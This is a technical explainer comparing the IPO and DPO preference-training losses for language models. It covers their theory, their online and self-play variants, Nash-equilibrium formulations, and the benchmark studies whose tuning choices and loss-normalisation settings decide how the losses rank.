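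*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect *likelihood displacement* and studies cases in which it is catastrophic. Its simplest experiments use single-token responses, with both IPO and DPO. The explanation involves the last layer of a language model, which computes each token's logit by multiplying the token's output vector by the model's internal state. To widen the gap between the logits of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, training moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way, and may raise it more than the preferred token's.

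In a made-up example, the preferred token has the vector (2, 1), the rejected token (2, 0) and a third token (0, 3). If the state starts at (2, 0), the logits are 4, 4 and 0, so the first two tokens have a probability of 49.5% each and the third 0.9%. The difference between the first two vectors is (0, 1). Moving the state by t in that direction changes the logits to 4 + t, 4 and 3t, so the gap h equals t.

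At τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. When training reaches it, the loss is zero, but the preferred token has a probability of only 0.2%, while the third token has 99.8%. At τ = 1, training stops at a gap of 0.5, where the preferred token has 60% and the third token has 3%.

DPO moves the state along the same line, since both losses depend on the policy only through h. Unlike DPO, IPO stops at a target, but this helps only if it reaches the target before the damage occurs. *Unintentional Unalignment* measured the output vectors of real models and found that, as in the made-up case, most of the difference between the two vectors was at right angles to the preferred token's vector.

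DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) adds a penalty to DPO's loss whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The penalty depends on the probability of the preferred response, not on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so one could also add it to IPO's loss.

### Mislabelled pairs

IPO's bounded target suggests that it should tolerate labelling mistakes. The algebra gives only partial support. Suppose that a share ε of labels, chosen at random, are flipped, and write t for the target 1/(2τ). The average loss on a pair is then

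(1 − ε)(h − t)² + ε(h + t)² = ( h − (1 − 2ε)t )² + constant

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the preference labels shrinks the target in the IPO loss, which on average has exactly the same effect as increasing τ to τ/(1 − 2ε). With 20% of labels flipped, training at τ = 0.1 is like training on clean labels at τ = 0.17. This holds for any network. A developer who knows the error rate can compensate by lowering τ, but with limited data the flips won't be spread evenly, and the model will learn the wrong preference from some pairs.

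Flipped labels can help DPO with the problem that IPO was designed to solve. If a pair has many labels that all agree, flipping 20% of them lowers DPO's optimal gap from infinity to 1.39/τ.

A single mislabeled pair can do more harm under IPO than under DPO. Suppose that training on similar pairs has already brought the gap to 5 at τ = 0.1, and the next label is wrong. IPO then pushes the gap back twice as hard as it pushes on a new pair at the start of training, and DPO only about 1.2 times as hard. IPO's push grows without limit as the gap widens, while DPO's never exceeds twice its initial strength. This is an example of the squared loss's sensitivity to outliers. The Savage loss, one of the six losses in Tang and colleagues' set, flattens out on badly misclassified examples and has proved robust to outliers in other applications.

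Testing these predictions would require flipping a known share of labels and retuning τ for each loss, which Tang et al., Rafailov et al. and Gorbatovski et al. did not do. Tang et al. ran one experiment with labels from a golden model and another with human labels, which are probably noisier. IPO's best β was about 1 with the golden labels and between 0.1 and 1 with the human labels. This difference is in the direction the formula predicts, but it is weak evidence because the judge and the opponent also changed. Noise alone could produce a tenfold shift only if 45% of the labels were wrong.

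## Training on the model's own samples

In the runs on fixed data, the policy kept learning from the same responses as it changed. The distribution μ from which those responses are sampled affects IPO's optimal policy more directly than DPO's. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, DPO has the same optimal policy for every μ that covers all the responses. IPO's optimal policy depends on μ even then, because IPO favours each response y according to p(y ≻ μ), its average win rate against responses drawn from μ.

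### Whom a response must beat

If there are only two responses and a share p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, then y₁'s win rate minus y₂'s is p − ½, whatever distribution μ the opponents are drawn from. With three responses, the choice of μ can change which one has the highest win rate.

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each alternative, which makes A the *Condorcet winner*. But if μ is uniform, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.53, 0.63 and 0.33, because B almost always beats C. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy produces B 71% of the time and A only 26%. A is the most likely output only if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples from μ.

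Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences, but for any particular set that has a Condorcet winner, some distribution does. The distribution they construct samples better responses more often, as a well-trained model would tend to do anyway.

Ranking all the responses correctly is harder. For some preferences without cycles, changing μ can move the best response to any rank except the last, and for others no μ that covers all the responses gives the correct order. Every μ gives the correct order if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition. The example above doesn't, because A beats C by less than B does.

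Even when μ can't change the order of the responses, it can change the gaps between their win rates. Chen and colleagues show that sampling top-ranked responses more often widens the gaps between them if there are a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one good response to another, and 99% prefer either of them to any bad response. If bad responses make up 90% of the samples and the two good ones split the rest equally, the good responses' win rates differ by 0.02. Without the bad responses, the difference is 0.2. At τ = 0.1, IPO's best policy would favour the better response by odds of 1.2 to 1 in the first case and 7.4 to 1 in the second.

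### Rounds in which each model writes the next one's data

Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to generate new responses and sometimes making it the new reference policy as well. Chen and colleagues model each round as a complete IPO fit. In the notation used here (their β is 1/τ), round t gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ + constant

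μ_t = λ π_t + (1 − λ) π₀

The parameter α controls how closely the reference follows the latest model, and λ is the share of responses sampled from the latest model. The rest come from a fixed source π₀.

If the rounds settle down, π_{t+1} equals π_t, and rearranging the first equation gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ) / ( τ(1 − α) ) + constant

Moving the reference therefore has the same long-run effect as reducing τ to τ(1 − α). In the leap-year example at τ = 1, one round of IPO produces a policy that writes A 30% of the time. With α = 0.9, further rounds raise this toward 80%. With α = 1, each round multiplies the odds of A by e^0.25 and the odds grow without limit, so A reaches 80% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

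Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse happens for all strongly transitive preferences in which every response has a strict advantage over the next one down. At α = 1, the policy converges to always writing the top response. At smaller α, it keeps some variety, but the top response's share approaches 100% as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows. They also argue that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent this, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. That is true at α = 1, but for any smaller α the formula above still contains log π_ref at full weight, so the reference affects where the rounds settle.

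Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and that π_ref and π₀ are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but a policy that starts near it will oscillate around it without settling if

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

For any preferences, with or without cycles, the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if

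α + (λ/2τ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

Here P is the table of preference probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest singular value of that table after subtracting ½ from every entry. For the three-response cycle, this singular value is a√3.

When each preference in the cycle has an 80% majority, a is 0.3. If the reference is fixed (α = 0) and all the data comes from the latest model (λ = 1), the policy oscillates when τ is below 0.17 and is guaranteed to converge when τ is above 0.26. Taking half of the responses from the fixed source halves both thresholds. Setting α to 0.9 raises the oscillation threshold to 0.40, and at α = 1 the policy oscillates for every τ. Chen and colleagues find that repeated DPO rounds can oscillate and collapse in similar ways.

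They also simulated these rounds, without a language model, on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each table, they took four responses to a prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair, and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Across 3,000 rounds, raising α or λ/τ increased oscillation on the cyclic tables and concentrated the policy on the transitive ones. Cycles were rare even though choosing qualities at random encourages them, so collapse looks like the more common danger.

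### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues update the data much more often. In their *online IPO*, the current policy, π, generates two new responses to each prompt at every training step, and a preference model trained on human comparisons then labels them. The loss, L_online, is IPO's usual loss with both responses drawn from π.

The training program computes the gradient as if the sampled responses were fixed data, even though changing π would change which responses are sampled.

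To see what this loss does, write u(y) for log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) again. The derivation of IPO showed that, apart from a constant, the loss for pairs from μ is

E[ h² ] − (2/τ) · E[ u(y) · ( 2p(y ≻ μ) − 1 ) ]

Now take the gradient and set μ equal to π. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of log π(y) is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Several terms vanish, which leaves

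−∇L_online = (4/τ) · E[ ( p(y ≻ π) − τ u(y) ) · ∇ log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

Apart from the factor 4/τ, this is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself minus τ times its KL divergence from the reference. Game theorists call playing against a copy of oneself *self-play*. IPO's squared penalty acts like the KL penalty when the pairs come from the current policy.

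The gradient is zero when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^( p(y ≻ π)/τ )

The policy π appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation constrains π without giving a formula for it. It is the formula for offline IPO's best policy with μ replaced by π, so a policy that satisfies it is the best response to itself.

### The preference game

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to solve a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better response. A player's payoff is its chance of winning, minus τ times its policy's divergence from the reference policy, plus τ times the divergence of its opponent's policy.

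A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by switching. The game treats the players alike, and its only equilibrium has both choosing the same policy, π*, which is the fixed point of online IPO. If a rival policy π′ can't gain by replacing π*, then

p(π′ ≻ π*) ≤ ½ + τ · [ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ]

So π* wins at least half the time against any policy that is as close to the reference as it is. A policy further from the reference may beat it, but only by a limited margin. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that offline IPO only computes the best reply to μ, so it gives no such guarantee against other opponents.

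In the earlier example with three responses, offline IPO with a uniform μ favored B because B does so well against C. Under online IPO, wins against C count for less as the policy writes C less often. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy writes A 54% of the time, B 41% and C 5%, so A, the Condorcet winner, comes first. If τ is above about 0.18, the policy still writes C often enough for B to stay ahead.

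Fresh samples also help with responses that an offline loss leaves unconstrained. If training shifts probability to some strange text, the policy will start to generate it, and the preference model will compare it with other responses. This protection depends on the quality of the preference model.

Online DPO doesn't solve this game. With two responses, where the samples come from doesn't change either method's optimal gap, so the IPO and DPO gaps still differ except at p = ½. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF's optimal policy is a fixed point of online DPO, so online DPO still has a sensible target.

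### Sampling between the policy and the reference

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent), makes the policy play against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues combined this idea with IPO's loss and called the result IPO-MD. Both of its responses come from a distribution proportional to

π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m

where m is the mixing weight. (They write β for it.) At m = 0 this is online IPO, and at m = 1 all the responses come from the reference policy. Sampling whole responses from such a mixture is impractical, so in practice the program mixes the two models' logits at each token, which gives a slightly different distribution.

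IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same fixed point, where the policy is the best reply to the mixture and the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the game with τ/(1 − m) in place of τ. Nash-MD changes the probability of only one response in each pair, while IPO-MD changes both, which can make IPO-MD's gradient less noisy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* adapts IPO-MD to safety training.

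### A tournament of online methods

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarisation. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model. The preferences came from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. The policies trained on news articles from the XSum dataset for up to 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step. Google's PaLM 2 compared their summaries of 2,000 other XSum articles. Each method ran with three random seeds, giving nine comparisons for each pair of methods.

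| Opponent | Online IPO preferred | Standard deviation (points) | Opponent's best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 | 1 |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 | 5 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 2.5 | 10 |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 3.0 | 0.008 |
| Policy-gradient RL | 79.1% | 1.2 | 0.05 |

The difference between IPO and IPO-MD is within the noise, and the other differences are well outside it. Online IPO's best τ was 1. DPO's best τ was five times IPO's, close to the factor of four that the expansion near the reference policy predicts.

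The researchers chose these settings in a way that favoured some methods over others. They picked the RL policy from six values of τ, judging it against the supervised model after 10,000 steps. For IPO, DPO and SLiC they tried five values of τ and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, then kept whichever of the 75 resulting policies did best against the RL policy. This probably exaggerates the margin over RL. SLiC did best at the largest τ they tried, so a larger one might have helped it. The best τ they report for Nash-MD is outside the range they say they searched. The comparison between IPO and DPO is the fairest because both had the same search, but it covers only one task and one small model.

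IPO's lead over DPO can't come from how it handles unanimous preferences, the problem it was designed to solve, because no pair here is unanimous. The preference model gives each pair a probability p, never exactly 0 or 1, and the training program weights the two possible labels by p and 1 − p. DPO's target is therefore finite, and IPO's target reflects the strength of the preference even though each pair appears only once.

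Calandriello and colleagues take the results as a sign that IPO and IPO-MD are closer to the Nash equilibrium, but beating five opponents is weak evidence for that. A direct test would be to train a new policy to beat each finished one and measure how often it wins. The equilibrium is also defined by the preference model, whereas PaLM 2 judged the comparisons.

In a separate comparison, the online versions of IPO and DPO both did much better than the offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the set-up greatly favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

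### Why fresh samples help

The advantage of online training is puzzling, because the preference model learns from the same human comparisons that an offline method uses directly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated it by using IPO's loss for both kinds of training, so that only the source of the responses differed. As in their study of loss functions, a large "golden" model stood in for human raters. It relabelled four public datasets, which consisted of summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. The policies and the preference models that guided online training each had 770 million parameters.

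Online training gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak win rate, on all four datasets. The differences were largest on summaries and helpful answers. The online runs used a single set of hyperparameters, while the offline results came from a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, so tuning can't explain the gap. The two methods did not use equal compute, because online training also has to generate text and train a preference model.

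Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

Online training uses more varied responses than offline training. To test whether this variety was enough to explain its advantage, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Except on Chatbot Arena, this policy did little better than one trained offline in the usual way. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the updates are identical. Only heavy shuffling did harm. It therefore matters when each pair is used in training, and pairs help most when a model close to the current policy wrote them.

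Offline training improved only slightly on the supervised model even when both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, which suggests that low-quality data was not the only thing limiting it. Tang and colleagues think this result conflicts with theory, which they read as predicting a policy better than the one that generated the data. IPO's theory predicts this only when the data come from the reference policy. In this experiment, the reference was the much weaker supervised model, and IPO's penalty keeps the policy close to it.

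Preference models were more accurate than offline policies of the same size at predicting which response in a pair would win. The preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. However, offline policies that classified more accurately didn't write better responses. Online policies wrote the best responses, even though their accuracy on the fixed dataset was below 50%.

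The researchers replaced IPO's loss with one that only raises the probability of the preferred response. The gap between online and offline training remained on most of the datasets they tried, but not on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap than it does with IPO.

Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters still did better with online training. On two of three datasets, the larger models nearly matched the results of online training when they trained offline on shuffled online data, but the gap between ordinary offline training and online training shrank much more slowly as model size increased.

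None of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap under IPO's loss. A further test varied which models wrote the responses in the offline pairs. Training went best when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, which is the policy's starting point. Pairing responses of very different quality didn't help if neither came from the supervised model. A developer who can collect data only once should therefore collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses.

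At the game's equilibrium, the log-ratio gap between two responses equals the difference in their win rates divided by τ, so a policy there should assign the higher log-ratio to the better of two of its own responses. None of the policies Tang and colleagues tested did so reliably better than chance, and they conclude that all of them were probably far from optimal. If the same is true of Calandriello and colleagues' policies, online IPO helps mostly by moving the policy in a good direction, rather than by reaching the equilibrium.

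### Moving the reference policy too

Online IPO samples responses from the current policy but still measures drift from the original reference. Other early online methods do the same, including the one in Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), where another language model labels the current policy's responses. In *BPO* (2024), Xu, Li and colleagues argue that the reference should be whichever model wrote the responses. They tested this with Gemma 2B on Reddit summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, using three random seeds and the same number of labels for every method. The table gives average win rates against the datasets' reference texts. The supervised model scored 52.1%.

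| Loss | Offline | Online, fixed reference | Online, moving reference (BPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 80.1% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| DPO | 77.2% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| SLiC | 82.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

Training on fresh samples added 7 to 11 points, far more than the differences between losses in either online column. With a fixed reference, IPO beat DPO on summaries, 83.7% to 77.2%, but DPO did better on harmlessness, 96.9% to 94.5%. All runs used τ = 0.1, which regularises IPO more strongly than DPO.

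The three losses scored almost the same with a moving reference. This may be because h is zero at every step when the reference is always a copy of the current policy, so the gradients of IPO, DPO and SLiC differ only by a positive constant factor. In that case, τ changes the size of each step and no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

This is the α = 1 case in Chen and colleagues' analysis, in which training leads to collapse or oscillation if it continues long enough. Xu and colleagues found BPO unstable. Performance deteriorated quickly when they trained a single set of LoRA weights (a small add-on to a frozen model), so they trained five sets and merged them. Their runs lasted at most 625 steps. The same reward model labelled the responses and judged the results, so the win rates couldn't be used to detect whether a policy had learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

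Fully online labelling is impractical with human raters, who can't judge new responses at every step. Xu and colleagues therefore split the same number of labels into two batches, training with DPO's loss and using the partly trained model to generate the responses for the second batch. The win rate rose from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. Fully online DPO with a fixed reference achieved a similar win rate on helpfulness and a lower one on summaries.

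A compromise is to let the reference move only part of the way. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues tried this in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) with SPIN, a method that uses DPO's loss to prefer human-written answers over those of the previous model. Their reference was a mixture of the previous model and the original one, as in Chen and colleagues' formula with α below 1. The mixture improved results on some tasks. They also found that the rejected answers should come from several earlier models, not just the latest.

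### Other routes to the equilibrium

More recent work tries to reach the equilibrium faster and more reliably. The three-response cycle with 80% majorities shows why this is difficult. At τ = 0.1, if a policy moves all the way to its best reply each round, its distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.7 per round. If it moves only halfway in log-probability, it circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. The average of all the policies along the way may still approach the equilibrium, but storing and running hundreds of past language models is impractical.

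Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, solve this by adding a trial step to each round. The policy first steps towards the best reply to itself, then returns to where it was and takes the real step towards the best reply to the trial policy. In the same cycle, moving halfway to the best reply in each step now halves the distance to the equilibrium each round, at least near the equilibrium. They prove that the final policy also converges geometrically for any preferences if the steps are small enough.

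Some earlier methods require a separate minimisation within every update, which can only be solved approximately for large networks. Zhou and colleagues' method, EGPO, instead uses gradients of an online version of IPO's loss for both steps of each update. In their language-model experiments, EGPO had higher win rates than the other methods they tested, given the same number of passes through the data.

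Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write Nash-MD, IPO-MD, EGPO and another game method, MPO, as versions of IPO's squared-error loss with two separate distributions. One supplies the pairs whose gap the loss adjusts, and the other supplies the opponents that determine each response's win rate. If every response has its own logit and the pair distribution covers them all, that distribution affects only the path of training, and the opponents determine where training ends. In ordinary IPO, μ serves as both distributions, which is why a single vote on a pair can be used in place of the difference in win rates.

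Horwitz and colleagues use this separation to change how the loss treats opponents. A response that wins half the time against every opponent has the same average win rate as one that always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Their method replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Compared with game methods that use the plain average, it improved win rates on safety without a statistically significant loss in general preference.

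Other work drops the KL penalty because it changes the game's equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove fast convergence to the original equilibrium, provided that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. This condition is demanding for text. If one response is a Condorcet winner, the only equilibrium without a penalty is to write that response every time, so the theorem doesn't apply.

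## Benchmark comparisons and the settings that decide them

Most developers choosing between IPO and DPO will compare the public benchmark scores of chat models trained with each loss, but the published results disagree. On Mistral 7B, one study ranked IPO last of four losses and another ranked it first of eight. The two studies used different benchmarks and different settings, and one setting, a detail of IPO's code, can completely change how IPO behaves.

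### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. IPO's derivation needs this sum because the KL penalty and the optimal policy are both defined over whole responses. But some programs divide the sum by the number of tokens before computing h, so h becomes a difference between two per-token averages and the target 1/(2τ) applies per token.

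Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have 200 tokens each and τ is 0.1, so the target is 5. With sums, training aims for a gap of 5 over the whole answer. With averages, it aims for a gap of 5 per token, or 1,000 over the whole answer. If both answers have L tokens, the averaged loss is

( h/L − 1/(2τ) )² = ( h − L/(2τ) )² / L²

where h on both sides is the summed gap. Averaging therefore has the same minimum as summing with τ/L in place of τ.

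| Form of the loss | τ | Target per token | Target for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Summed | 0.001 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Averaged | 0.2 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Averaged | 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |

A normal training run is unlikely to reach a gap of 5 per token. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer's tokens an average log-probability of −1, raising the probability of every token to 1 adds only 1 per token to the gap. The other 4 must come from the rejected answer, whose tokens would have to become about 55 times less likely on average.

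The fixed target that distinguishes IPO from DPO then has almost no effect. At τ = 0.1 and 200 tokens, averaged IPO and DPO both start with a slope of 0.05 toward widening the gap. When the gap reaches 46, DPO's slope has fallen to 2% of its initial value while averaged IPO's is still at 95%, so IPO restrains the policy less than DPO does.

Averaging also changes the optimum when responses differ in length. If each response has its own logit and the data cover them all, the averaged loss is lowest at

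log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = |y| · ( p(y ≻ μ)/τ + c )

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. There is a break-even win rate, −cτ, at which a response keeps its reference probability. Above it, a long response gains more than a short one with the same win rate, and below it a long response loses more. This is no longer the best policy under J_IPO.

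TRL, a widely used training library from the AI company Hugging Face, has used both forms. In January 2024 Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, with ten values of τ from 0.01 to 0.9. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from single responses marked good or bad. TRL's IPO code summed the log-probabilities at first. After consulting IPO's inventors, Hugging Face switched to averages and repeated the runs. IPO then performed as well as DPO and better than KTO.

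Hugging Face wrote in a later version of its *TRL documentation* that the loss uses averages "as per the paper", although the published formula does not divide by length. The same passage describes the setting as the reciprocal of the gap, but the target gap is half the setting's reciprocal.

Hugging Face's current guide, *DPO Trainer*, offers IPO as an option with a default τ of 0.1 but does not specify whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. For a separate trainer in the same library, Hugging Face does specify that IPO uses length-normalised (averaged) log-probabilities. A developer who copies τ from a paper that used sums when the trainer uses averages, or the reverse, could easily be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

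Gorbatovski and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and their best τ for IPO on UltraFeedback was 0.001. For 200-token answers, that corresponds to 0.2 if the log-probabilities are averaged instead. TRL's default of 0.1 is therefore close to a good value if the code averages them, and about a hundred times too large if it sums them.

### One setting for every loss

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) drops the reference model and adds a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The researchers used TRL to train Mistral 7B on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch, with beta set to 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss.

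They started from three models: the base model, the base model after supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The table gives their scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| Base, then supervised fine-tuning | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
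| Instruction-tuned | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

IPO scored lowest from the first two starting points and highest from the third. Its lead over DPO there was 0.09, which is too small to mean much. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of about two points, the mean of 160 answers has a standard error of about 0.16. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently did best, but DPO beat it from the second starting point and IPO beat it from the third.

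The base model's poor results are unsurprising because DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, so a policy can lower either loss without becoming likely to write a good chat answer. Supervised fine-tuning normally teaches the model to write such answers before preference training. CPO's extra term teaches this during preference training, and KTO also rewards good responses separately from bad ones.

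The form of the loss may explain why IPO did so much worse than DPO. The study appeared three months after TRL began averaging log-probabilities over tokens in the IPO loss, so its IPO runs probably had a target of 5 per token and were less constrained to stay close to the reference model than the DPO runs. Saeidi and colleagues did not vary τ, so they could not test this explanation.

The other benchmarks don't rank the methods consistently either. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, IPO scored 19.9% and DPO 36.0% when training started from the base model. Their scores were nearly equal, at 31.3% and 30.6%, when it started from the supervised fine-tuned model, and IPO scored higher, by 38.1% to 33.6%, when it started from the instruction-tuned model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two scored within a percentage point of each other for all three starting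 models.

Two of the study's printed averages are misleading. When training starts from the base model, IPO has the best "average" in a table that includes GSM8K, but that column averages only the two question-answering tests and omits IPO's weak maths score. After supervised fine-tuning, the table of seven reasoning tests gives an average of 65.6 for DPO and 67.2 for IPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.3, which puts it ahead. The printed 65.6 matches DPO's question-answering average, so someone probably copied it from the wrong table.

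Saeidi and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data for the supervised fine-tuned models. With all four losses, MT-Bench scores peaked at between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. The full-data scores therefore come from policies that were already past their peaks, perhaps by different amounts.

### Searching for the best setting

Changing the settings for each loss can change how the losses rank. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For its comparisons, the paper searched four learning rates for each method, because the choice strongly affected the results and the best rate differed between methods. It also searched each method's own settings, including values of τ from 0.01 to 1 for IPO.

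"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" includes a comparison using Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the UltraChat dialogues and then trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored about 12%, DPO about 15% and SimPO about 21%. These scores are length-corrected win rates on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the model's answers against its own.

Gorbatovski and colleagues later used the same base model, datasets and benchmark, and a similar range of learning rates. SimPO scored 23.1%, close to its earlier result, but IPO's score doubled to 24.5%, the highest of the eight losses. Their best τ for IPO was a tenth of the smallest value in the SimPO paper's search.

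If the SimPO paper's code summed the log-probabilities, its search missed IPO's best region, which could explain the low score. If the code averaged them, the search covered equivalent values, and something else must explain the score. The value of τ alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

Gorbatovski and colleagues, who had no new method to promote, tested each loss on the same fine-tuned model and preference pairs, tuning the settings for each loss separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried six values of τ and three learning rates for both DPO and IPO. The table shows the best results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult user prompts with those of a fixed opponent. Kimi K2.5 graded the MT-Bench answers in this study.

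| Model and benchmark | Fine-tuned only | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO | Best pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.3% | 26.8% | 28.2% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 2.6% | 19.0% | 19.1% | 21.5% | 20.9% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 3.33 | 3.81 | 3.71 | 3.82 | 3.67 | 3.81 |
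| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 4.14 | 5.31 | 5.22 | 5.31 | 5.52 | 5.16 |

IPO and DPO have very similar scores. IPO's largest lead, 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, is hard to distinguish from noise, since a single score there has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Luck also inflates the best score, because the researchers chose settings by performance on the benchmark they reported. If 18 runs were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 1.5 points too high. Averaging each loss's three best runs shrinks IPO's lead to 0.9 points (27.1% versus 26.2%).

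SimPO had only seven runs on the 8B model, all at one learning rate, so the search was not perfectly equal. Larger searches favour methods with more settings to tune. *SimPER* (2025) counts one setting each for DPO and IPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tried seven values of τ for DPO and up to twelve combinations of settings for SimPO. It then tried four more learning rates with the two best configurations.

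Changes to the training procedure had much larger effects than switching between DPO and IPO. ORPO and ASFT are losses designed to combine supervised fine-tuning with preference training in one stage. In a separate experiment with the 8B model, training with ORPO in one stage gave 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ORPO's preference term alone gave 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%.

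Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a strength parameter like DPO's to both ASFT and ORPO. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score by 8. ORPO gained 7 and 3.5 points, respectively. Without this tuning, a benchmark table would have made ASFT look far worse at summarization than it is. The shared fine-tuning stage needn't be large. Models that used 5–10% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 training dialogues in that stage reached at least 95% of the scores they achieved with all of them.

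Among the tuned losses, the main difference was again between pairwise and pointwise losses. On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference in the expected direction on all four measures. On the 3B model, the AlpacaEval 2 difference was only 0.5 points.

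Pairwise losses do not always beat pointwise ones. The researchers also tested pairwise and pointwise versions of a loss that replaces the usual score, the log-ratio of policy to reference, with a term based on the forward KL divergence. The pairwise version again did better than the pointwise one, but on maths problems with a 14-billion-parameter model it averaged only 28.4%, compared with 32.3% for IPO and about 31% for the four standard pointwise losses. A poor choice of score can therefore hurt performance more than using a pointwise loss does. The results support treating DPO and IPO as interchangeable after tuning, but they do not support extending this to every pairwise loss.

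### A reference policy that moves

The comparisons so far kept the reference policy fixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed updating it during training on fixed data. They report that the resulting "trust region" methods, TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, are less prone to over-optimisation than the originals and perform better on dialogue, summarisation and general chat benchmarks.

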